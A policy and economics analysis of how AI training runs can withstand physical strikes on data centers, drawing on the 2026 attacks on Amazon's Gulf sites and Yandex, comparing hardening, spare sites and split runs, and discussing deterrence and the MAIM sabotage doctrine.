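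The company had prepared for a smaller loss. In routine exercises, its staff switched off a single site and shifted that site's work to the other five. If the six were equal in capacity, each could be up to 83% busy and the other five could still absorb the loss of one. To absorb the loss of three, the company would have to keep half of its total capacity spare instead of a sixth, which few companies would pay for unless they expected such an attack.

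Losing several sites in the same year is unlikely if sites fail independently. If each of six sites had a 5% chance of going down in a year, the chance of losing three or more would be 0.22%, or about one in 450. But an attacker can cause several failures together by choosing several targets. If there is a 5% chance of a campaign that takes down three sites in a year, the chance of losing three or more is at least 5%.

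Taxi bookings, payments, deliveries and email suffered, and customers in several other countries lost service too. Yandex had not restored everything by October 12, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). By November 10, 33 days after the first strike, it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customer data and declared the other 3% permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

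A provider can restore access to data long before it repairs the buildings, by using copies on other machines. Meduza expected a full recovery to take months. Yandex was unsure of the financial effects, and on October 29 it withdrew its forecast for the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

### What happened to the supercomputers

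The closest evidence on AI training comes from Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Two were in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, so all three were at sites that stopped completely. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI but have little effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

On October 26, ten days after that assessment, Yandex announced that all three machines were undamaged. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that they had already been moved to new sites and would soon start work, while Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026) describes the move as still to come. Either way, the machines were not yet running again 18 days after the strike on Sasovo and 15 days after the one on Vladimir.

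This account comes from Yandex, which had an interest in reassuring investors. If it is right, a run on Chervonenkis would have lost at least 18 days even with a perfect checkpoint.

The account also gives a reason to keep an empty hall at another site, with power, cooling and network connections ready. Yandex lost the use of its training machines because the buildings around them stopped working. It could not easily have bought replacements, but it could move the originals. With such a hall available, most of the remaining delay would be the time to pack, transport, reinstall and test the machines.

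A frontier cluster would be much harder to move. 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers at eight chips per server, and the new hall would need as much cooling and as large a network as the old one. An owner could reduce the delay by moving the machines in batches and restarting the run on the first batch. If half the machines were working after three weeks, the run could continue at half speed while the rest arrived.

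### Why a training run differs from cloud services

Most of what failed in the Gulf and in Russia was ordinary cloud computing, such as storage, databases, websites and apps. This work is made up of many small, separate pieces, so a provider can move some, slow others down and leave the rest offline. Yandex kept part of its business running this way with half its data centers damaged. A synchronous training run, by contrast, needs one large block of connected chips, or software that can work without one.

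Protecting data is the easier problem for a training run. Cloud providers hold the files of many thousands of customers, some of whom keep only one copy, whereas a run's state is a single collection of files, a few terabytes in size, that its owner can copy abroad every day. An owner who kept a checkpoint outside the two affected regions would not have been among AWS's unlucky customers.

Capacity is the harder problem. Most AWS customers are small compared with AWS, so other regions had room for them. A frontier run may be its owner's largest single job, and no provider is likely to have tens of thousands of suitable chips free. That AWS customers were able to move is therefore good evidence for keeping backups in another region, but only weakly suggests that a frontier run could move as easily.

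Both cases support placing the spare where the same attacker is unlikely to strike. Yandex's six data centers were in different towns but all in western Russia. The new Vladimir site has a delay of less than one millisecond to its neighbor, which suits banks whose records must match at all times. Light travels about 200 km through fiber in a millisecond, so a delay that short also requires the two sites to be fairly close together. A checkpoint copy doesn't need such a fast link, so its owner can store it farther away.

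A state with long-range weapons can reach sites hundreds of kilometers apart, so distance alone is not enough to protect a spare site. AWS customers who moved to regions outside the war could keep operating. For a developer, though, a spare in another country may bring difficulties such as export rules for chips and a greater risk that somebody steals the weights. A smaller spare in a safe country could be a reasonable compromise, since even a half-size spare removes most of the delay.

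The two wartime cases are also a biased sample, because a company that moves its work smoothly after losing a building seldom makes international news. Even Yandex's first failover would have looked like a modest success if the strikes had stopped on October 8. The cases show that a determined state can use up spare capacity meant for one accident, but they can't be used to estimate how often backups fail.

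The effects on AI also extend to sites that have not been attacked. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, and the project is reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Changing plans at that stage costs much less than losing a cluster, but it still removes capacity a developer may have been counting on as a spare.

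### Protection after the strikes

Governments and operators have responded mostly by adding protection. In late August 2026, before the strikes on Yandex, President Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that the rules were also affecting data centers, especially those that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers.

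Such a rule takes part of the budget decision away from the owner. Losing control of a site would itself be a kind of outage, so an operator might spend more on visible protection than the expected-delay formula would justify, and less on spare capacity that an inspector can't see. The strikes on Yandex don't show whether the decree works, because they came about six weeks after the decree, too soon for much construction.

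Some Russian operators had begun to strengthen the defenses around equipment outside their buildings, which looks like a sensible place to start. The damage at AWS included interrupted power, and at Yandex the supercomputers reportedly survived while their data centers stopped. Transformers and cooling units often stand in the open and can take a long time to replace, so a barrier around them may prevent more delay per dollar than a stronger roof over the chips.

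Suppose six idle months cost $200 million, as in the earlier estimate for a $2 billion facility. A $10 million barrier would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an outage by five percentage points. It is less certain that a barrier could do this. Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens, and the oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many of these defenses can't guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

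Physical protection often gets 5% or less of a data center's construction budget, and sometimes under 1% at major companies, according to Dunton (2025), in a report for the Security Industry Association. For a $2 billion facility, that would be at most $100 million, and sometimes less than $20 million. The association represents companies that sell such protection, so it has an interest in saying that owners spend too little, but the AWS and Yandex cases lend the claim some support.

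*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, notes that data can move but data centers cannot, and that technology companies have no air defenses of their own. In Russia, companies still pay much of the cost of air defense. Prokopenko's *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (2026) describes this as an unregistered tax on their revenue.

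CSIS returned to the subject in November 2026, after the strikes on Yandex, when Rajic (2026) argued in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* that policymakers need to consider protecting the physical infrastructure as data centers continue to expand. If a government does provide air defense, the owner can put more money into what only an owner can arrange, such as spare transformers and a plan for borrowing chips. If it doesn't, an owner facing a hostile state is at a disadvantage in the contest over a single site, and the contest models then favor recovery.

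Others put more weight on dispersal. Within days of the Gulf strikes, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, called for dispersing data centers and treating them as critical infrastructure. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that cheap drones have turned concentration from a cost advantage into a security risk. Dispersal protects a training run only if the owner also has software that can continue the run without one of the sites.

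Ukraine's data centers have been under attack for longer, and its officials say they are moving equipment underground, transferring data to the cloud and relocating some infrastructure abroad. The UAE is also considering underground data centers. Burying a site that draws hundreds of megawatts would be expensive, and its cooling and grid connection would still have to reach the surface, where they would need protection or spares.

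## A worked comparison for a hundred-day training run

Barriers, borrowed chips and second sites all lower the expected delay, so an owner can compare them by how much they lower it. The arithmetic is short, but most of the inputs are guesses, so it helps to know which ones could change the result.

### The break-even rule

Write the expected delay as a × p × L, where a is the chance of an attack, p the chance that it succeeds and L the delay that follows. Suppose that, for the same money, the owner can either cut p by a fraction x or cut L by a fraction y:

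with protection: a × p × L × (1 − x)

with recovery: a × p × L × (1 − y)

At equal cost, protection is better than recovery if it cuts an attack's chance of success by a larger fraction than recovery cuts the delay. The other terms in the comparison cancel. In the equilibrium split that Paarporn and Xu derive, the same test applies to the last dollar spent on each.

If an owner buys both measures, the expected delay is a × p × L × (1 − x) × (1 − y), so each measure saves less time than it would alone.

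Some measures also cost time when nobody attacks, for example by slowing the training. If that certain loss is h days, then:

expected delay = h + a × p × L

Now the chance of attack no longer cancels, and the owner needs an estimate of it.

### One run and its options

Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Length of the run if nothing happens | 100 days, at one site |
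| Chance of an attack during the run | 10% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 50% |
| Day of the strike | Day 50 |
| Time to rebuild the site | 180 days |
| Effect of hardening | Halves the chance of success |
| Spare site | Half the original speed, 7 days to start |
| Run split over two sites | A successful attack disables one; training is 3% slower throughout |

A recent off-site checkpoint survives in every case, so the example ignores the few hours of rollback loss.

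With no extra defense, the expected delay is 0.1 × 0.5 × 180 = 9 days. Hardening the site cuts it to 0.1 × 0.25 × 180 = 4.5 days.

On the spare site, the remaining 50 days of work take 100 days. If the owner needs the spare, the delay is 7 + 50 = 57 days. The expected delay is 0.1 × 0.5 × 57 = 2.85 days. The spare cuts the delay by 68%, while hardening cuts an attack's chance of success by only 50%, so the spare is the better choice if both cost the same.

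To match the spare, hardening would have to lower an attack's chance of success to 16%. Under the contest success function with an intensity of 1, halving the chance takes three times the original protection, and reaching 16% takes 5.3 times. At an intensity of 2, the multiples are 1.7 and 2.3.

The split run loses half its speed on day 50, which adds 50 days, and its overhead adds 3 more whether or not anyone attacks. Its expected delay is 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 5.5 days. (Strictly, the slower run has 53 days left on day 50, which would make it 5.65.)

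| Option | Chance of a successful attack | Delay if it succeeds | Certain delay | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra defense | 5% | 180 days | None | 9 days |
| Hardening | 2.5% | 180 days | None | 4.5 days |
| Half-speed spare | 5% | 57 days | None | 2.85 days |
| Hardening and spare | 2.5% | 57 days | None | 1.4 days |
| Split over two sites | 5% | 50 days | 3 days | 5.5 days |

Hardening saves 4.5 days by itself but only 1.4 once the spare exists.

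The calculations for the spare and the split both assume that speed is proportional to the number of chips. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested something close to this by adding borrowed chips to a run partway through. A model with 2 billion weights trained on four learners, and four more joined for half of the computing. This cut the training time to 75% of the original, exactly what proportional speed would give, and barely changed the model's scores. With ordinary synchronous training, the same extra chips did not shorten training, because moving data between distant sites used up the time they saved.

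Borrowed chips could also help a split run. Suppose that a week after losing a site, the owner borrows chips equal to a quarter of the original cluster. The run then continues at three-quarters speed. This cuts the delay from 50 days to 19 and the expected delay from 5.5 days to 4, which is slightly better than hardening.

### Changing the inputs

The chance of attack has no effect on the ranking of hardening and the spare, because neither slows the run. It does matter for the split, which beats an undefended single site only if:

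3 + a × 0.5 × 50 < a × 0.5 × 180, so a > 3/65, or about 4.6%

It beats hardening only if the chance of attack exceeds 15%, and the spare only above 86%. These thresholds rise in proportion to the overhead:

| Permanent overhead | Split beats no extra defense if the chance of attack exceeds | Split beats hardening if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 15% |
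| 5% | 7.7% | 25% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |

An owner can measure the overhead in a trial run but can only guess at the chance of attack, so it makes sense to reduce the overhead first. At 1%, splitting the run is worthwhile even against a fairly unlikely attack. The overhead also recurs with every run, so ten such runs at 3% would lose 30 days for certain.

The split looks worse if the guards who protected one site now have to cover two. If each site gets half the protection and the attacker concentrates on one, the attacker's chance of success rises from 50% to 67% at an intensity of 1. The expected delay becomes 6.3 days, and the threshold for beating an undefended site rises to 5.3%.

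Rebuilding could well take longer than 180 days. The Amazon data centers struck in the Gulf were still offline after 198 days, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Construction times give a rough upper range for a complete rebuild. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The fastest gigawatt-scale project, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, aimed to do it in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

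If rebuilding takes a year, the expected delay doubles to 18 days with no extra defense and to 9 days with hardening. With a spare site it stays at 2.85 days, because the run finishes there before the original site returns. Hardening would have to lower an attack's chance of success to 8% to match that. If rebuilding takes only 60 days, the expected delay is 1.5 days with hardening and 1.7 with the spare. The two delays are equal when rebuilding takes 114 days.

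The date of the strike affects only the options that continue the run at reduced speed. On the spare, the delay is 7 days plus the days of work remaining, so a strike on day 10 delays the run by 97 days and one on day 90 delays it by 17. Hardening is better against strikes before day 17, and the spare is better after that. If every day is equally likely, the average delay on the spare is still 57 days, so day 50 fairly represents a random strike. An attacker who wanted the longest delay would strike early, when there is also less work to lose.

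The spare still beats hardening if it takes up to 40 days to start, or if it runs at only 38% of the original speed.

### Losing the spare in the same campaign

So far the spare has always survived. Let q be the chance that the attacker also destroys it in the same campaign, leaving the owner to wait the full 180 days:

expected delay = 0.05 × [(1 − q) × 57 + q × 180] = 2.85 + 6.15q

This stays below the 4.5 days from hardening only if q is less than about 27%. Having the spare is better than not having it at any q below 100%, provided it costs little.

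For the split run, losing both sites gives 5.5 + 6.5q, which beats an undefended site as long as q is below 54%.

The 2026 strikes suggest that the chance of losing a spare along with the main site can easily exceed 27% when the two are close together. Two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates went down. A developer training in one of those two, with a spare in one of the region's other two zones picked at random, would have had a 50% chance of losing both. The same calculation for Yandex, which had strikes on three of its six sites, gives 40%. The expected delay with a spare is 5.9 days at 50% and 5.3 days at 40%, both worse than with hardening.

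These cases are a biased sample, so both figures are probably too high for attacks in general. The figures also apply only to spares in the same region as the main site, but a spare in another country is not necessarily safe. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged an Amazon data center in Bahrain on the same morning as the strikes in the Emirates. An owner with a main site in the Emirates and a spare in Bahrain might have lost both without the attacker aiming at the spare.

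The spare also has to survive for a long time. A half-speed spare needs 107 days to start up and finish the run, so q should cover that whole period, not only the first night.

### What the options cost

The break-even rule compares options of equal cost, but these options differ greatly in cost. This comparison prices them for a site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Five data centers of at least that size were due to open in 2026, according to Quartz.

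Epoch AI models the annual cost of such a site at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion in total, which comes to $23 million a day. That covers equipment, buildings, financing, power and staff. The total would be about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

**Hardening.** The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* prices a layered defense against small drones at $74 million for a military installation five miles square, plus $5 million a year for support. The equipment lasts four to five years. If the owner spreads the purchase price over that period, a hundred-day run's share, including support, is about $6 million. Smaller systems cost much less. The office's five options start at $1.2 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Says Upfront Costs To Protect Military Installations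 From Drones*. In Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk*, executives who sell such systems say data centers pay from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions.

A company that sells walls and protection for servers says they add 5–7% to the cost of a data center, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. PitchBook (2026) puts construction at about $10.7 million per megawatt before chips and servers, while Epoch AI estimates $14 million for everything except computing hardware. Protecting a one-gigawatt data center this way would therefore cost between $535 million and $980 million. Epoch AI's model assigns 13% of building costs to each year, so a hundred-day run's share is $19–35 million. Adding the drone defense brings the total for hardening to roughly $24–41 million per run.

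Moving the site underground would cost far more. In Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, the owner of a Kansas bunker firm says hardened underground space costs over $2,000 per square foot, twice the price of building above ground. If that added another $14 billion, the run's share would be $500 million. This estimate is too high because power and cooling equipment would not double in price. Even a perfectly safe bunker could save only the 9 days the run is expected to lose.

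A half-size spare costs $1.16 billion for a hundred days. Leaving it switched off would save only about 7% of that in electricity, reducing the cost to $1.08 billion.

The owner pays for **borrowed machines** only when it needs them, but then ties them up for 107 days. At Epoch AI's figure for annual cost, taking half a gigawatt of its own machines away from other work for that long costs the owner $1.25 billion. With a 5% chance of needing them, the expected cost is $62 million.

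Renting is much more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, at $9.52 an hour in late November. If each chip with its share of the server and network draws 2 kilowatts, half a gigawatt can power 250,000 chips, and renting them for 107 days would cost $6.1 billion. The expected cost is $306 million, assuming that many chips are available to rent.

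**A split run.** The 3% overhead adds three days of computing, which cost $70 million. The owner also needs a second set of defenses, because the price of drone defense grows in proportion to the number of sites.

Calculating a total also requires putting a dollar value on each day of delay. A low estimate is $23 million, which is what the owner already pays for a day of progress. A developer in a close race might put it at $100 million.

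| Option | Expected delay | Price for the run | Total at $23 million a day | Total at $100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra defense | 9 days | None | $210 million | $900 million |
| Hardening | 4.5 days | $24–41 million | $129–146 million | $474–491 million |
| Idle half-speed spare | 2.85 days | $1.08 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.37 billion |
| Own machines as spare | 2.85 days | $62 million expected | $129 million | $347 million |
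| Rented machines as spare | 2.85 days | $306 million expected | $372 million | $591 million |
| Hardening, own machines as spare | 1.4 days | $55–72 million expected | $89–106 million | $198–215 million |
| Split over two sites | 5.5 days | $70 million | $198 million | $620 million |

The idle spare ties for the shortest delay of any single measure but has by far the highest total cost. It is better than no extra defense only if a day of delay costs more than $176 million. An owner should therefore plan to borrow from its own machines before considering keeping any idle.

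The cheapest plan at either value is to harden the site and prepare to borrow machines. Hardening halves the chance of having to borrow, which saves $31 million in expected borrowing costs, about what the hardening itself costs.

These prices favor large sites. A drone defense for a site a tenth of the size could cost the same $74 million, which is 32 days of that site's running costs, compared with three days for the larger site. Forbes reports that only certain government agencies may bring down drones in the United States, so a private owner there may be unable to buy the whole defense.

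### Errors that distort the comparison

Counting borrowed machines as free because the owner already has them understates the cost of the spare by $62 million. The true cost may be higher still, since machines that could earn the market rent are worth about five times what they cost to run. Market rents also change. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that spot rents for the B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, while prices for 24-month contracts rose 14%. An owner who takes machines away from customers may have to compensate them too. Amazon's refunds to customers in the Gulf for March alone cost it an estimated $150 million, according to Forbes.

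Adding up savings that overlap is another error. Hardening alone saves 4.5 days and the spare alone saves 6.15. Adding these gives 10.65 days, more than the expected delay of 9. Together they save about 7.6 days.

The costs compared must also cover the same period. Most of the money spent on walls and drone defenses protects later runs. If an owner charged their full price to one run, hardening would appear to cost $0.6–1.05 billion, close to the cost of the idle spare.

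Counting only delay leaves out the damage to the site. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs $44 billion, including the computing hardware. If a successful attack destroyed a tenth of it, the expected loss would be 5% of $4.4 billion, or $220 million. Hardening halves that loss and so pays for itself even without counting the delay it prevents, while a spare doesn't reduce the loss. With the damage included, hardening is clearly cheaper than borrowing machines when a day of delay costs $23 million, and the two cost about the same when it costs $100 million. Insurance is unlikely to cover the damage, since data center policies typically exclude war, according to a broker who spoke to Forbes.

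Finally, the owner can rehearse a move to the spare to find out whether it takes 7 days or 20, but nobody can run a comparable test to learn whether a wall halves an attacker's chance of success. If hardening prevents only one in ten otherwise successful attacks, the expected delay is 8.1 days, and if it prevents eight in ten, the expected delay is 1.8 days. At $23 million a day, hardening covers its price if it prevents at least 12% of these attacks at the low end of the price range, or 20% at the high end. The case for some hardening is therefore fairly safe, but whether it beats a rehearsed spare depends on the share of attacks it prevents, which the owner can't check.

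## How a rival responds to a run that recovers quickly

The worked comparison assumed a 10% chance of attack regardless of which defenses the owner bought. But attackers consider what an attack would achieve before launching it. A rival might leave a run alone because it would resume within a week, or might plan a larger attack because a small one would no longer delay the run enough.

### When fast repair removes the reason to attack

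Chen, Touati and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure*, study a defender who has to keep n points connected, as in a communications network. The moves come in this order:

1. The defender builds links between the points, possibly more than the minimum.
2. The attacker sees the network and may cut some links.
3. The defender may rebuild.

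Each link costs the defender c_D to build and the attacker c_A to cut. Time runs from 0 to 1, the attack comes at time τ, and repair takes a further τ_R. The defender's payoff is the share of time the network works minus its spending on links, and the attacker's is the share of time the network doesn't work minus the cost of cutting links. Both sides know all the costs and times, so Chen and colleagues can work backward from the last move.

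As long as the defender would rebuild even a completely destroyed network, the attacker gains at most τ_R. If τ_R is less than c_A, cutting even one link costs the attacker more than it gains, so the attacker does nothing. The defender then needs only n − 1 links, the fewest that can connect n points.

If repair takes longer, the attacker would find it worthwhile to cut up to k links, where k is τ_R / c_A rounded down. The defender can build a network that survives k cuts, which takes n(k + 1)/2 links, rounded up. It can also build the minimum number of links, accept one cut and repair it, or build nothing until the moment of attack has passed.

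Their example has ten drones that relay communications after a disaster, with c_D = 0.05, c_A = 0.125 and an attack at τ = 0.3. The formulas give these results:

| Repair time, as a share of the period | Links built beforehand | What the attacker does | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | 9 | Nothing | 0.55 |
| 12.5–25% | 10 | Nothing | 0.50 |
| 25–37.5% | 15 | Nothing | 0.25 |
| 37.5–50% | 9 | Cuts one link, which the defender repairs | 0.125, falling to 0 |
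| Over 50% | None | Nothing, as there is no network | 0 |

With ten links the network is a ring, so the attacker has to cut two links to break it. That costs 0.25, more than the outage is worth if repair takes less than 25% of the period. In general, an attack on a network that the defender will repair doesn't pay if:

repair time < number of parts the attacker must destroy × cost of destroying each

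Doubling the number of parts that must fail therefore deters an attacker as well as halving the repair time does.

Fast repair also costs money. When Chen and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply as repair gets faster, the defender's best plan is moderately fast repair, taking 25% of the period, with a little redundancy from the ten-link ring. Repairing fast enough to deter attacks without any redundancy would cost at least 0.59, more than the 0.55 the defender would gain.

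A training run is a very different system, but an attacker can make the same kind of calculation. An attack pays if:

chance of success × days of delay × value of a day's delay to the attacker > cost of the attack

Suppose a rival values each day of delay at $1 million, and an attack with a 50% chance of success costs $20 million, including the risk of retaliation. The attack is worthwhile only if success would delay the run by more than 40 days. A site that takes 180 days to rebuild is worth attacking, and so is a run with the half-speed spare from the worked comparison, which limits the delay to 57 days. A full-speed spare that takes over in a week would deter the attack.

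Recovery can't deter very cheap attacks. Harris and Harris heard of one that might cost $30,000. To deter an attack at that price with the same chance of success, the owner would have to recover within an hour and a half. Protection has to make such attacks more expensive before recovery can deter them. Governments can also raise the cost to attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, to the theft of model weights and attacks on AI infrastructure.

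A theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* covers attackers who adjust their effort gradually instead of choosing only whether to attack. When prevention halves the damage from each unit of effort, the attacker also halves the effort, so total harm falls to a quarter. The paper attributes this double effect only to prevention. But faster recovery should have a similar effect on an attacker who wants delay, because it also reduces what the attacker gains.

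If the chance of attack in the worked comparison fell in proportion to the delay an attack would be expected to cause, hardening would cut the expected delay from 9 days to 2.25 instead of 4.5. The half-speed spare would cut it to 0.9 days instead of 2.85. The spare would still be better, but its advantage over hardening would shrink from 1.65 days to 1.35.

Defenses can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them, though a secret spare still shortens an outage. An owner could announce that it has moved a run to another site in a rehearsal, without revealing where that site is.

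### Larger, repeated and different attacks

An attacker in Chen and colleagues' game can also try to do more damage than the defender is willing to repair. If the defender would rebuild at most six links, the attacker considers cutting seven. The network then stays down for the rest of the period, so the attacker prefers to strike as early as it can without making repair worthwhile again. If the defender will repair the network anyway, the timing doesn't matter to the attacker. The equivalent attack on a training run would destroy so much hardware that the developer abandons the run.

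Fast recovery from a small attack can make a large one more likely. Suppose a day of delay is worth one unit to a rival, and that a strike on one site costs the rival 20 units and a campaign against several sites costs 150. For simplicity, assume both always succeed.

| Owner's spare | Delay from one strike | Rival's net gain | Delay from a campaign | Rival's net gain | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
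| None | 100 days | 80 | 200 days | 50 | One strike |
| Nearby | 10 days | −10 | 200 days | 50 | Campaign |
| Out of the rival's reach | 10 days | −10 | 60 days | −90 | No attack |

Buying the nearby spare increases the owner's delay from 100 days to 200, because the rival switches to the campaign. The distant spare prevents both attacks. The worked comparison fixed the chance of losing the spare along with the main site, but here that chance depends on which attack the rival chooses. An owner should therefore judge a spare by the largest attack that a rival would be willing to launch.

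Attackers do widen their targets. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that after the March strikes on Amazon, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms as targets. The strikes on Yandex also continued after the company moved its work away from the first site. The attackers may have planned the wider campaign from the start, so neither case shows that good recovery provoked it.

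A rival could also repeat a small attack. If each success delays the run by seven days, the rival needs 26 successes to delay it by 180 days, or about 51 attempts at a 50% chance each. At $20 million per attempt, the attacks would cost about $1 billion. At $30,000 per attempt, they would cost only $1.5 million, which any state could afford. The defender would learn from the early attempts but would also need new spares every time an attack destroyed hardware.

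The attacker may also turn to theft or tampering, since restarting from a recent checkpoint undoes neither. In the earlier example, the owner lost 40 days of work because tampering went unnoticed for that long. If a strike sets the owner back only seven days, tampering becomes the more attractive way to delay the run.

Even if a run recovers quickly, a rival might undermine trust in the model by falsely claiming to have tampered with it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden code in American training runs, or just claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models for sensitive uses. Making the claim would take almost no effort, and restoring a checkpoint wouldn't disprove it. Provenance logs might, which is a reason to spend part of what faster recovery saves on detection and record-keeping.

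### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The rivals who matter most may be states that want to stop a run altogether. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that major powers will threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and propose ways to make those threats stabilizing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction.

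The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait for it to finish. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead, and all have a reason to negotiate limits.

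The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes and wider hostilities. Starting with the least severe attacks gives the other side a chance to stop. The clearest proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore depends on AI projects staying easy to disrupt.

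In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that burying data centers would be slow and costly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centers are too large and produce too much heat to go underground easily, and that defending against every kind of sabotage would take resources away from AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* also raises the possibility of agreements not to fortify data centers, modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. Building data centers in remote places would also help, because sabotage there would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

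### What changes if a run can restart within days

The main objection to mutual sabotage is that a state can rebuild destroyed data centers, move training to other facilities or spread it over many sites (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). A rival that doubts its attack would succeed has less reason to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack, or see that trigger coming, because progress toward superintelligence may consist of many small steps.

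*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, takes the objection further. Developers who discover sabotage can restore the last good version of the model, so the attack only delays them. The threat of a delay is weak against a state that believes it is competing for world dominance. To strengthen it enough, the attacker would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

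MIRI also cites tabletop exercises in which players took the roles of the United States and China. Both sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both usually carried on at a reduced speed. The essay's author had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. These results come from a small sample of people playing a game, but they are consistent with how training runs work, since losing a few days of work rarely ends a hundred-day run.

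Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. If better recovery halved the chance of a six-month delay, that would fall to about 13%. These are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney treats them as largely independent.

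A six-month delay is a useful standard for comparing kinds of damage. An attack that erases only the state of a run delays it by far less than that if an off-site checkpoint survives. Destroying a site can cause a delay that long, since Amazon's sites in the Gulf were offline for more than six months. A developer with good checkpoints and no spare hardware can therefore recover quickly from much of the sabotage at the bottom of the ladder, but is still vulnerable to the strikes at the top.

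Fast recovery could make a crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. Even a well-dispersed run might not survive the most extreme attack. Delaney notes that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids across the country and set AI back by years.

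Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the threat alone forces that state to spend money on defenses instead of research. They add that if the state fortifies its data centers while refusing inspections and talks, other states learn that its intentions are hostile and can prepare. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data center while it was still under construction, so building the defenses would provoke an attack.

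That reply is more persuasive for some defenses than for others. An underground complex takes years to build, and satellites can watch the work. A checkpoint is a few terabytes on ordinary disks, and a plan to borrow chips from another site is a document and some software. Rivals would struggle to detect either one or verify a ban on it. Developers also can't give up fast restarts for the sake of stability, because ordinary breakdowns interrupt large runs every few hours or more often. An agreement to stay vulnerable could realistically cover buildings and concentrations of chips, but not checkpoints.

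MIRI proposes moving the trigger for action much earlier, to when advanced chips are produced or concentrated in data centers. At that stage, outsiders can see what is happening and have more time to respond. Fast recovery would matter less under such a rule, because the aim would be to prevent the run from starting.

### What a delay costs in a race

The worked comparison counted every day of delay equally, but in a race the harm from a delay depends on how far ahead the developer is. A month's outage cuts a six-month lead to five months, but it puts a developer with a three-week lead more than a week behind.

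The next table shows the chance that the developer loses its lead, for cases where staying ahead is what matters. It keeps the assumptions of the worked comparison, with a spare that always survives and an attack that is equally likely on any day of the run.

| Defense | 5-day lead | 30-day lead | 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hardening | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Half-speed spare | 5% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
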